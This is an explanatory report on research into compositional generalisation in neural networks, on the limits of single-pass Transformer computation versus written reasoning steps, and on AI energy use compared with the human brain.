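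Suppose the training data applies three steps in the order filter, mode, sort, and the test applies them in the order sort, filter, mode. Both orders always return the string's most frequent vowel, such as "a" for "banana". A network can therefore pass this test by reusing the overall mapping it already knows, without carrying out any of the three steps.

The order mode, sort, filter gives "a" for "banana", as the two earlier orders do. For "pepper", however, mode picks out "p", which filter then deletes, so the answer is empty, while the earlier orders give "e". Pruthi and colleagues call two sequences equivalent if they have the same effect, but they found that partial overlap also helps a network, so they grouped sequences whose outputs matched on as few as 1% of 1,000 random strings.

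Their main comparison was between "direct" networks, which trained only on final answers, and "step-by-step" networks, which also trained on the result after each function. For sequences of six functions, they varied the share of test sequences that had an equivalent in the training data:

| Test sequences with an equivalent in training | Accuracy of direct networks |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 6.2% |
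| 50% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 22.0% |
| 70% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 78.2% |

In a second set of functions, each function replaced every letter with another according to a random table, so no two sequences of functions had the same effect. The direct networks learned the training sequences perfectly and scored 90–100% when applying those sequences to new strings, but they scored zero on new sequences of every length from two to six. The step-by-step networks were nearly perfect on the same test.

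Adding a function that does nothing raised the direct networks' scores from zero to nearly perfect. "Do nothing, table 1, table 2" has the same effect as "table 1, do nothing, table 2", so random splits now put equivalent sequences in both the training and test sets. Earlier researchers had used such a function as harmless padding. Pruthi and colleagues argue that many reported successes of direct networks come from such overlaps.

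Accuracy also depends on where each function appears in the training sequences. For each position, Pruthi and colleagues measured the mismatch between training and test with the same sum that self-distillation reduces, Σ p ln(p/q), where p is a function's share of that position in the test and q is its share in training. If sort comes first in 90% of training sequences and filter in the other 10%, and the test reverses these shares, the sum is about 1.76. Accuracy fell steadily as the mismatch grew, even for step-by-step networks. Those networks also did well only on sequences about as long as those in training. Where the data contained many equivalents, they sometimes took shortcuts, writing wrong intermediate results followed by the right answer.

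These networks had three layers, but twelve-layer networks showed the same pattern, and so did Google's one-billion-weight Gemma 3 1B after further training. Pruthi and colleagues also trained Meta's Llama3-8B to predict the output of real programs. Its accuracy on held-out programs rose substantially if the training set included other programs that did the same job, and very little otherwise. This was true even when random strings replaced the function names. Accuracy on a few functions improved without equivalent programs in the training set, and they do not claim that equivalence was the only cause.

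Redhardt and colleagues' networks also gave only final answers, yet they handled tasks with new effects. The difference probably comes from how the parts are combined. Adding modules together is a single operation, and slightly changing their strengths only slightly changes the answer, so a network can learn a lot from similar tasks. In a chain of random letter tables, changing one table changes nearly every letter of the result, and each step needs the result of the one before. Pruthi and colleagues also used only six functions in each set, so it is unclear whether training on hundreds would have helped.

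### New sentence structures

*Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) attributes the failures on new sentence structures to a lack of variety among the structures in the training data. COGS has about 400 nouns but only three ways of building a noun phrase: a name, a simple phrase such as "a cat", and a phrase such as "a cat on a mat". Training shows a network hundreds of nouns that behave alike, so it can infer that a new noun will too. With so few structures, it has little evidence that "a cat on a mat" is the same kind of thing as "a cat".

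To test this, they added other kinds of noun phrase to the training data but never put a phrase like "the pizza in the oven" in subject position. Each row of the table includes the additions from the rows above it.

| Added to the training data | Example | Accuracy on "The pizza in the oven burned" and similar sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "a cat on a mat", as object | 1.7% |
| Phrases with a participle, as subject | "a dog eating a bone" | 6.2% |
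| The same, as object | "a cat chasing a mouse" | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | "a big dog" | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses | "a small mouse that walked" | 55.4% |
| Plurals | "big dogs" | 69.3% |
| Verb tenses | "will walk" | 73.3% |
| Two invented kinds of noun phrase | "big dogs a1 a bone" | 92.4% |

The first row is a control for the amount of data. Moisio and colleagues swapped words within existing sentences to enlarge the original training set to the size of the largest version, and this made no real difference. Adding verb tenses does not make noun phrases more varied, and the small gain from it is well within the variation between training runs. That variation was large, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points in the row for relative clauses.

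They tested the idea on 120 versions of SCAN, adding variety to verbs, phrases and whole commands, and holding back one example of each kind. For all three, accuracy began at 0–3% and rose to between 60% and 90% as variety increased. New structures were no harder than new words once training offered similar variety in both. But adding variety to one part of the commands could lower accuracy on another. With many verbs in the training data, adding 90 kinds of phrase cut accuracy on a new verb from 93% to 76%, probably because each item then had fewer examples.

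On SLOG, a harder successor to COGS, more varied training data and a simpler output format raised average accuracy from 27.7% to 47.7%, but accuracy on subjects containing a relative clause rose only from 0% to 1.8%. A lack of variety in training therefore explains much, but not all, of the original failure, which cannot be blamed on the Transformer alone. Moisio and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy usually levels off before 100%.

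These results also do not contradict the theorem in *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization*, which concerns sentences that grow without limit. Moisio and colleagues left out the tests with deeper nesting because those tests require variable names that never occur in training.

### Which tests are fair?

The failures on COGS count against the Transformer only if the training data gave it a reasonable chance. In 2019, Geiger and colleagues proposed that a test is fair if the training data includes every pairing of rule and input type needed by a simple learner that memorises which kinds of input each rule accepts. The COGS test is unfair by this standard because the training data contains no sentence whose subject includes a prepositional phrase. Jabbar and colleagues went further in 2025 and called the task ill-posed, noting that language models with ordinary pretraining,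 which have seen such subjects elsewhere, solve it without trouble.

In 2023, Wu and colleagues blamed the format of the answers. COGS numbers each variable by the position of its word. In the training data, prepositional phrases modified only objects, which come late in a sentence, so no variable inside one had a low number. Adding filler words such as "um" and changing the word order raised accuracy from 0% to 20.5%.

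Moisio and colleagues accept that format matters but don't think it is the main obstacle. Adding participle phrases as both subjects and objects raised accuracy to 32.0%, while adding them only as subjects left it at 0.2%. If low numbers had been the main difficulty, adding the phrases only as subjects should have been enough. They also reject Geiger's standard as too strict, because people readily understand a long subject with a structure they have never seen before.

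That comparison with people is weaker than it looks, since an adult reader has heard many thousands of varied noun phrases and the original network saw three kinds. The original COGS data is equally consistent with a grammar that allows prepositional phrases in subjects and one that doesn't, so on this point the critics are right about the original test. But the task was solvable, because networks reached 92.4% without seeing the missing structure in subject position. They needed enough similar cases to make one grammar the better guess, and Geiger's standard doesn't allow for that kind of evidence.

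The disagreement makes old scores hard to interpret. Keysers and colleagues proposed measuring a test's difficulty by how much its combinations differ from those in training, and found that accuracy fell as the difference grew. In experiments by Moisio and colleagues, accuracy rose as the difference grew, because the difference came from extra variety in the training set. They also cite a 2023 study in which the same models ranked in different orders on several tests of compositional generalisation.

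### Puzzles at the frontier

Commercial models have meanwhile become much better at puzzles built from simple parts. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. The rule often combines several simpler ones, such as moving a shape and then recolouring it. Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025), which introduced the test, reported a score of 3% for OpenAI's o3. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

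ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid pairs with small interactive environments whose rules the player has to discover by acting. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

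These scores show that systems built on neural networks can solve unfamiliar puzzles by combining simple rules. They do not show what the network itself learned to combine, because the model writes out long reasoning before it answers and the surrounding software accounts for the 30-point gap between the two setups. The direct networks that scored zero for Pruthi and colleagues had neither the written reasoning nor the software.

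Nobody outside the companies knows what the models trained on. Keeping the test puzzles secret prevents a model from memorising them, but a secret puzzle may still have the same underlying rule as one in the training data. A seemingly new puzzle may be no newer to the model than the sequence "sort, filter, mode" was to a network trained on "filter, mode, sort".

The small studies are just as poor a guide to large models. They use only a handful of functions or a few hundred words so that the researchers know every training example. If Moisio and colleagues are right that variety in the training data is what matters, a three-layer network's score of zero predicts little about a model trained on a large part of the internet, because that model's training data is far more varied.

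Connecting the two kinds of evidence would require a commercial-size model, a complete record of its training data, and test items whose overall effect appears nowhere in that record. The Llama3-8B experiment is a step in that direction, but Pruthi and colleagues had to assume that the model's pretraining had included no practice at predicting program outputs. Their only support for this assumption was the model's score before they trained it further.

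## How much can a network work out in one pass, and do written steps remove the limit?

The direct networks that failed on new sequences of functions had to answer in a single forward pass, whereas the models that solve ARC puzzles write thousands of tokens first. This matters because a forward pass has a fixed length, so a 32-layer model applies 32 layers to every input. A longer prompt gives each layer more to compute in parallel but adds no layers, so a task whose steps depend on one another can eventually need more sequential steps than one pass can perform.

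### Following a chain of links

Suppose a prompt lists the links A→D, D→B, G→H, B→E and E→C, and asks where you end up if you start at A and follow four links. The answer is C, reached through D, B and E.

In a single pass, the last position of the prompt starts with A. In layer 1, its query matches the link that begins with A, and attention brings back D. Layer 2 can then use D to find B, layer 3 can use B to find E, and layer 4 can use E to find C. A query depends on what the position held when the layer began, so no layer can look up D's link until an earlier layer has retrieved D. More attention units in the same layer don't help, because they all start from A. A three-layer network gets only as far as E.

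The network could follow the path faster if the other positions worked at the same time. The position that holds D→B could look up B's link and store a two-link jump from D to E. Another round would give four-link jumps, and ten rounds would cover 1,024 links. But each position in a language model can look only at earlier text, and here every link on the path comes before the link that continues it. The last position therefore has to follow the path by itself, one link per layer.

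With written steps, the first pass only has to look up D, which the model adds to the end of the text. The next pass starts from D and looks up B, and two more passes look up E and C. A single layer that can do one look-up is enough for a path of any length, provided the model writes one token per link.

### What the proofs establish

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proves a limit for a single attention layer. The proof uses a prompt that names the mother of each of n people, then gives each mother's profession, and finally asks for the profession of John's mother. The position that produces the answer has access to "John" but not yet to his mother's name, so it cannot give more weight to the profession it needs. Attention combines the whole list of professions into a weighted sum. With H attention heads that each produce d numbers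 of p bits, that sum and its normalising total carry H(d+1)p bits.

An arbitrary table with n entries takes n log₂ n bits to write down. If the sum carries fewer bits, two different tables must produce the same sum, and the layer will give a wrong answer to some question about one of them. With 32 units, 128 numbers per unit and 16 bits per number, the sum carries 66,048 bits, enough for a table of about 5,300 people. For 10,000 people, the proof shows that the layer gets at least 17% of random questions wrong. The argument does not work for more than one layer, as Peng and colleagues point out.

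In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) proved the bound that *Beyond the Black Box* describes. A network with L layers cannot apply L functions in sequence unless it grows wider as inputs lengthen. With one extra layer, or with a single layer and written steps, a network whose width barely grows can do the task easily. The proof relies on each position seeing only earlier text. If positions could see later text too, about log L layers would be enough.

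This bound is extremely weak at realistic sizes, because it applies only when H·d·p is at most n raised to the power 2^(−4L). For two layers the power is 1/256, so with a million tokens the bound covers only networks whose H·d·p is at most 1.06, which is smaller than any real network's. For a two-layer network with an H·d·p of 1,000, the bound applies only to prompts of at least 10^768 tokens. The theorem proves that width is a poor substitute for depth as inputs grow without limit, but it cannot be used to predict when any existing model will fail.

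Most other results compare a forward pass with a circuit of fixed depth. Theorists build a small circuit for each operation in each layer and join them, so a fixed number of layers gives a fixed depth. The gates they need depend on the network's numerical precision. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that AND, OR and NOT gates are enough if each number has a fixed number of bits. Circuits of this kind provably cannot tell whether a long string contains an odd or even number of ones. If the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input's length, attention can average accurately enough to count. The circuit then also needs majority gates, which puts it in the class TC0.

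Written steps enlarge both classes. Li and colleagues showed that a fixed-depth Transformer can reproduce any circuit with T gates by writing on the order of T tokens. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) showed that it can imitate t steps of a Turing machine, a simple model of an ordinary computer, by writing t tokens. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a long tape. The network has nowhere to store a tape, but Kolaitis and Sengupta describe how it can recover the symbols from its written tokens, each of which records one step of the machine. The network adds up the earlier movements to get the machine's current position, finds the last step at which the machine was there, and reads off the symbol it wrote.

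Some of these results need no unproved assumption, while others do:

| Result | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|
| One attention layer cannot combine two large tables (Peng and colleagues) | None |
| L layers cannot apply L functions in sequence unless the network's size grows as a power of the input length (Chen and colleagues) | None |
| With fixed precision and fixed depth, no network can tell odd from even counts at every length (follows from Li and colleagues) | None |
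| T written steps are enough for any circuit with T gates (Li and colleagues) | None |
| With polynomially many written steps, Transformers solve exactly the problems that take polynomial time (Merrill and Sabharwal) | None, but the proof uses idealised attention and slightly altered normalisation |
| At realistic precision, no fixed-depth network can follow every sequence of order-dependent operations in one pass | TC0 and NC1 differ |
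| No fixed-depth network can always tell in one pass whether a route exists through one-way links (Peng and colleagues) | A computer with very little working memory cannot do this either |

### Tasks with a known ceiling

He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested the theory in *Ceiling of a Task*, using a task for which the theory makes an exact prediction. A twenty-sided die has 60 rotations that leave its shape unchanged. Given a list of these rotations, the network must name the single rotation that has the same effect as doing them all in order. Order matters, so counting how often each rotation occurs does not give the answer. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no fixed-depth network that answers in one pass can do noticeably better on long enough lists than guessing, which is right one time in 60.

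They trained small networks without written steps and gave them the correct running result at every position, to rule out a weak training signal as the cause of any failure. Networks with two layers kept track of about 8 rotations, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110. Longer lists did not change these figures. Networks that wrote down each running result were right every time on lists of up to 128 rotations. When He and colleagues replaced the written results with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, in line with the 1.7% expected from guessing. Filler tokens add positions to a pass but not layers.

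The theory explains the results on large models less well. He and colleagues gave Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights the same task in words, with a prompt that listed the effect of every rotation used. Without written steps, no model scored above 3%, even on lists of four rotations. Depth cannot explain this, since a trained four-layer network can handle about 30 rotations. With written steps, the largest model scored 62% on four rotations, 29% on eight and at most 7.5% on longer lists. He and colleagues say their theorem explains the decline, but answering correctly for twelve rotations takes only twelve look-ups in the prompt's table. The model had enough room to write these out and still made mistakes.

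He and colleagues also tested four open reasoning models on mathematics problems. They let each model finish its reasoning, altered the text, and made the model answer immediately. Replacing the reasoning with filler lowered scores on MATH-500 by 52 to 60 percentage points, and lowered Qwen3-32B's score on a 2024 competition by 82 points. Shuffling the sentences changed scores by at most 4.5 points, but shuffling the individual tokens lowered them as much as deleting all the reasoning. The models were mostly copying the answer from the finished text. When given only the first half of its reasoning on the competition problems, Qwen3-32B answered 33% correctly, and that half already stated the right answer in 38% of cases. These models had learned to reason before answering, so the test may understate what a model trained to answer directly could do.

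### Several steps without writing any

Questions about remembered facts are harder than the chain of links because the facts are in the weights, not the prompt. To name the birthplace of a singer's mother, a network has to retrieve the mother's name and then use it to retrieve the birthplace. If the layers that store the birthplace come before the layer where the mother's name emerges, they have already run by the time the name is available. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises studies of the internal workings of such networks, which found that the linking name (here, the mother's) does appear but later layers often fail to use it.

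In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on questions that took two, three or four steps. The networks learned to answer in one pass, but the training data they needed grew exponentially with the number of steps, and the number of layers they needed grew linearly. Ordinary text provides little such practice. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), researchers pretrained models with 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens. They then gave the models the birth years of three people, said which of the three each of three other people shared a birth year with, and asked when one of the second group was born. No model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing.

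In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, so the models could not have memorised the combinations. Without written steps, the models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a familiar one. Training repeats familiar facts in many contexts, so perhaps they end up in more than one layer and are easier to reach when needed.

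Models can also fail to recall a fact when asked about it in reverse. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often could not answer questions that started from B, which they called the reversal curse. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. Training on "A is B" adjusts the weights to produce B after A, but doesn't train them to produce A after B. The failure disappears when the statement is in the context window, because the position that holds B can attend to A. Written steps help little with facts held only in the weights, because a model can't write down a name that nothing in the text leads it to recall, though it may find the name by listing candidates. Training on a fact in both directions removes the problem for that fact, so the reversal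 curse is better evidence about training data than about network depth.

Newer models do much more in a single pass. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould, Woodruff and co-workers, tested 14 models on questions from 43 benchmarks without letting them reason in writing. It estimated how long a person would need for questions that each model answered correctly half the time. For GPT-5.5 this was about three minutes. That time had doubled roughly every 373 days since GPT-2 (with an uncertainty range of 167 to 691 days), and extending the trend gives about 25 minutes by 2030. Early measurements already put OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra at about 30 minutes.

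An informal test with newly invented questions makes the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra easier to see. Each question pointed to a city whose airport is named after an inventor. The models had to count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the chemical element with that atomic number. Each row of the table adds one more step to working out the city. The models answered each question 20 to 50 times, without written reasoning.

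| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Astra still gets worse as the chain lengthens, but it reaches its limit about two steps later. This may be because its looped design runs a block of layers more than once for each token, so a later round can use facts stored in layers that an earlier round has passed. A fixed number of repeats is still a fixed depth, as He and colleagues note, so looping raises the limit but does not remove it.

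### Long multiplication and the puzzle dispute

In 2023, Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested language models on multi-digit multiplication, logic puzzles and a small optimisation problem. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time, and scores fell quickly as the problems needed more steps. Peng and colleagues suggest that their theorem for many layers goes a long way towards explaining these failures, since multiplication is a case of evaluating a circuit. But the theorem is about circuits in general, and multiplication is an easy case that lies in TC0. In principle, a network of fixed depth and moderate size can therefore multiply numbers of any length in one pass. The failures on multiplication are better explained by training, which did not find that solution.

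In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), researchers at Apple raised a similar doubt about models that do write out their steps. They used four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another pair's agent unless their own agent is present. The other two puzzles involved jumping checkers and rearranging blocks. The reasoning models of early 2025 solved small versions but failed completely beyond a certain size. They also wrote less on the largest puzzles, and giving them the solution method in the prompt did not help.

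Critics replied that the test itself caused some of the collapse. Solving the Tower of Hanoi takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks. If a model uses ten tokens for each move, 12 disks take 40,950 tokens and 13 take 81,910, which exceeds the 64,000-token output limit of some of these models. A model that lists the moves once in its reasoning and again in its answer runs out of tokens at 12 disks. In River Crossing, the researchers marked models wrong for failing to solve puzzles with six or more pairs, which have no solution when the boat holds three people.

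The Apple team accepted the point about River Crossing and restricted its analysis to fewer than six pairs, where the models still failed early. Critics had also suggested that giving the models the method for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help because they had already learned it. The team repeated that test on the checkers puzzle, which is less familiar and needs fewer moves, and got much the same result.

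*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a replication by another group, supports each side on one puzzle. When River Crossing was limited to solvable versions, models handled more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi they still had trouble at around eight disks, even when they could solve it in stages. Eight disks need 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens by the same estimate, so an output limit cannot be the cause. Limited depth cannot be the cause either, since a model that writes down the position after each move needs little work to choose the next one. The 2025 models were unreliable at carrying out a long, repetitive procedure, and a better model can improve on that, as GPT-5's success on the tasks set by Altabaa and colleagues suggests.

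A system with tools can write a program instead of listing the moves itself. To move n disks, the program moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the n − 1 on top of it, using the same procedure for each smaller stack. Alex Lawsen, one of the critics, reported in June 2025 that several models could already write this program when he asked for a 15-disk solution. Current coding agents can write and run it, and the same program works for three disks and for 20, which need 1,048,575 moves.

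### Proofs with millions of lines

The strongest evidence that AI systems can sustain long chains of dependent steps comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with an internal version of Claude over about six weeks. Claude's attempt in August had failed. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks every deduction against basic axioms. It has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The next day the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof. Several independent checkers, written in different ways, also accepted the proof.

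A long proof is a hard test of composition, because later results depend on earlier ones and Lean rejects any step that does not follow. The checker catches each error where it occurs, so the common argument that errors must pile up as a model's output grows does not apply here. Many parts of a proof are independent of one another, so the 17 million lines are not a single chain of 17 million steps. The files average about 97 lines, and a model can write one while relying on checked results from the others. As in the chain of links with written steps, but on a much larger scale, each pass does a little work and the text carries the result forward, so the proof is not evidence about what a network can do in one pass.

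International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. The proof would be stronger evidence about planning if Claude had chosen the approach itself. It does show that frozen Transformers with written steps and tools can combine known results into very long new arguments.

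### Cost, easy mistakes and missing checkers

Written steps remove the depth limit by adding forward passes, each of which takes more computation. Training cannot shorten the reasoning to a fixed number of tokens on tasks like the rotations, as He and colleagues show, again assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ. Developers can cut repetition and needless checking, but not the steps that depend on earlier ones. The most general result is that polynomially many steps are enough for any polynomial-time problem, but Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a polynomial can be very large, and running a big model that many times is often impractical.

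A proof search can also succeed when most of its attempts fail. If one attempt in a thousand gives a valid lemma, the checker finds it and the system discards the rest. Someone who asks a model a question usually gets only one attempt, which is why a system can contribute to a famous proof and still get an easy question wrong. Qwen3-32B, a much weaker model than Claude, got four rotations wrong more than a third of the time even when given the full table. An agent can narrow this gap by handing the routine parts to a program, as with the disks, if it recognises that the task needs one.

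Most work has no equivalent of Lean. A second model can grade the reasoning, but if it grades each step in a single pass, it has the same depth limit as the model it is checking. According to He and colleagues, a one-pass grader can check a running list of rotations, because each entry follows from the one before and the next rotation. If the reasoning skips many steps, however, the grader would have to redo the missing work, which it cannot do in one pass. Lean avoids this problem by rejecting any proof with a gap its kernel cannot fill.

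Even a perfect checker only confirms that a proof establishes the statement someone wrote down. International Business Times reports that, for the Riemann hypothesis, two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files matched the standard library's version. Mathematicians had agreed on that statement long before. For a legal opinion or a medical diagnosis, nobody has written criteria for correctness that a program could check, so a program can't separate the wrong attempts from the right ones.

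## How much energy do AI systems use compared with a brain?

Each step that a model writes out takes another forward pass, which uses electricity. The common comparison between the brain's 20 watts and a data centre's many megawatts doesn't account for how much work each does. Watts measure only the rate of energy use, and a data centre may be serving millions of people while a brain serves one.

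*Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025) models a single server with eight of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. The server draws about 7 kilowatts when busy, as much as 350 brains. At the paper's median estimate of 0.31 watt-hours (Wh) per answer, an hour's electricity is enough for about 23,000 answers. To match that, 350 people would each have to produce an answer of about 225 words every minute, which means talking at normal speed without a pause.

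### Energy per word

A 20-watt brain uses 1,200 joules a minute. People converse at about 200 words a minute, so speech takes 6 joules a word. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) uses a mid-range figure for AI models of 0.0005 Wh, or 1.8 joules, per token. That is 3.6 joules a word at two tokens a word, or 2.4 at the paper's own ratio of 0.75 words per token. The paper's full range is 0.0001 to 0.002 Wh per token, depending on model size. At two tokens a word, this is 0.7 to 14 joules a word, so small models use less energy per word than the brain and the largest use more.

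*More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) compared the energy that brains and language models use per word. For people, it divided the brain's energy use by speech rates, which it assumed were normally distributed between 100 and 300 words a minute. For models, it doubled the energy per token of 12 models from ML.ENERGY, a public benchmark, to get energy per word. The models used less energy per word than people (p < 0.001).

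The test cannot show whether the two sets of figures cover the same things. ML.ENERGY measures only the AI chips, which use 50–70% of a data centre's energy, according to *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026). The rest goes to ordinary processors, memory, cooling and machines on standby. At Google, the total is about 1.7 times what the chips use. If the figure of 1.8 joules a token also covers only chips, applying Google's ratio raises the model's 3.6 joules a word to 6.2, about the same as the brain's. Oviedo and colleagues' estimate includes the whole server and cooling, and its 0.31 Wh for about 300 tokens works out at 5 to 7 joules a word. For large models on H100 chips, then, the model and the brain use roughly the same energy per word.

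The brain's 20 watts also power sight, balance and breathing. Olin-Ammentorp counts all of it because a brain cannot switch those functions off. By the same reasoning, one could count the hours when a person says nothing. Litowitz and colleagues cite a study in which people spoke about 16,000 words a day, and dividing the brain's daily energy use by 16,000 gives 108 joules a word. That overstates the energy used for talking, since people do much else in a day, but it shows how much the result depends on what is counted. Idle time matters less for AI, at least in a busy service. At Google, standby machines account for only about a tenth of the energy of a typical prompt.

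A model's low energy per word depends on processing many users' requests together in a batch. Olin-Ammentorp gives the energy per token as (mb + k)/b, where b is the number of requests in the batch, k is the fixed energy for moving the weights and m is the extra energy for each request. If k were 60 joules and m were 1, a token would take 61 joules for a lone user and 2 joules in a batch of 60. Measurements differ by a similar factor. Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, used about 1 Wh per answer in a benchmark that ran one request at a time, and 0.04 to 0.05 Wh in two that ran many together, after Oviedo and colleagues adjusted for numerical precision.

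A household robot that runs its own model cannot batch its requests with those of other users. The brain also works without batching, and its synapses hold an estimated 59 to 590 terabytes, while the largest accelerator in Olin-Ammentorp's survey had 0.288 terabytes of memory. The brain is still far more energy-efficient than a large model serving a single user who needs an immediate reply.

Hidden reasoning increases the energy used per visible word, even in a well-filled batch. When Oviedo and colleagues raised the median output from 300 tokens to 5,000, the median energy rose from 0.31 to 3.91 Wh. If the user sees only a 225-word answer, that is 63 joules per visible word. People also think before they write, so it makes more sense to compare whole tasks. The brain uses 3.91 Wh in about 12 minutes, so on a question that would take a person an hour, the model uses less energy than the brain,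 provided its answer is as good. The comparison should also account for wrong answers. In the competition results described earlier, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 12 times as many tokens per problem as GPT-4o, but only five times as many per problem solved.

### The energy cost of learning

A brain running at 20 watts uses 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, on hardware that performs 10¹² operations per joule, uses 10¹⁴ joules, or about 28 gigawatt-hours (GWh). On these figures, training one model takes about as much energy as 8,000 brains use while growing up.

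The figure of 10¹² operations per joule is reasonable for a chip at full speed. Most of the 170 AI accelerators in Olin-Ammentorp's survey fall below 3.5 × 10¹². The figure is optimistic for a whole training run, because large clusters reach only 45–55% of their rated speed, according to Litowitz and colleagues, and the rest of the data centre also draws power. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took 246 million hours of H100 time and 310 GWh, which is 1.26 kilowatts for each chip in use. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. At half that speed and 1.26 kilowatts, it performs 4 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 70 GWh, compared with 28 GWh at 10¹² operations per joule. Newer chips do more work per joule, so 28 GWh is plausible for them.

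Published totals for real models are of the same order of magnitude or higher. NDTV Profit's *AI Hidden Load* cites a Stanford review's figure of 50 GWh for training GPT-4. Training Grok 4 took 310 GWh, as much energy as nearly 90,000 brains use in 20 years. Those totals cover only the final training run, and Epoch AI finds that companies use many times as much computing on experiments, dead ends and models they never release.

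The estimate for humans is also incomplete. Olin-Ammentorp counts the whole body's 100 watts, since a child learns by moving around and handling things. On that basis, a person uses about 22 megawatt-hours in 25 years, roughly the energy needed to train a model with 10 billion weights. Neither figure includes the energy used by the evolution that gave the child a brain ready to learn.

Developers can copy a trained model, whereas every person has to learn afresh. Divided among 8,000 users, the 28 GWh of training energy comes to 3.5 MWh each, as much as a brain uses in 20 years. Divided among a billion users, it comes to 28 Wh each, which a brain uses in under an hour and a half. A billion is realistic, since TechRadar's *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops* reports that Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in August 2026. But developers replace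 their models often, and each new model adds another share of training energy per user.

For the largest runs, training can use more energy per query than answering does. If a model answers a billion queries a day for a year, a 28 GWh training run adds 0.08 Wh to each query. A 310 GWh run adds 0.85 Wh, more than Oviedo and colleagues' estimate for producing the answer. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a framework for company accounts, gives an example in which training makes up 32% to 56% of the emissions from a firm's AI use. The share depends on how many tokens the model processes in its lifetime, which no developer of a frontier model discloses.

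Training a model takes thousands of times more energy than a person's brain uses in 20 years of growing up, mostly because the model needs far more words. Someone who speaks 16,000 words a day and hears as many encounters about 230 million words in that time. A model trained on ten trillion tokens processes about 7.5 trillion words, or 32,000 times as many. The model uses less energy per word, about 13 joules if training takes 28 GWh, compared with 54 for the person if all of the brain's energy use is counted.

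Comparing word counts understates how much a person learns from, because people also learn from sight, touch and the results of their actions. On the other hand, the model learns dozens of languages and more subjects than anyone could study. Still, people show that a physical system can learn to reason and converse from a few hundred million words and a great deal of other experience. Olin-Ammentorp attributes part of the brain's efficiency to selective updating, in which an experience changes only the regions involved. Standard training adjusts every weight using all the data, and researchers have not yet found a selective method that works as well for large language models.

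### From single prompts to agents

*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed disclosure by a large AI company. It reports that the median text prompt in the Gemini app used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh, their host computers 0.06, and standby machines and cooling 0.02 each. Counting only the chips in Google's most efficient data centres gives 0.10 Wh. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query without explaining the calculation. Epoch AI independently estimated 0.3 Wh. Older estimates of about 3 Wh assumed outdated hardware and no batching.

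Google's median describes a typical prompt but is a poor guide to total energy use. Elsworth and colleagues ranked Gemini's models by average energy per prompt and reported the average for the model that handled the middle prompt. They chose this measure because a small share of prompts, some with very high token counts, uses a disproportionate amount of energy. The median doesn't reflect how much those prompts add to the total.

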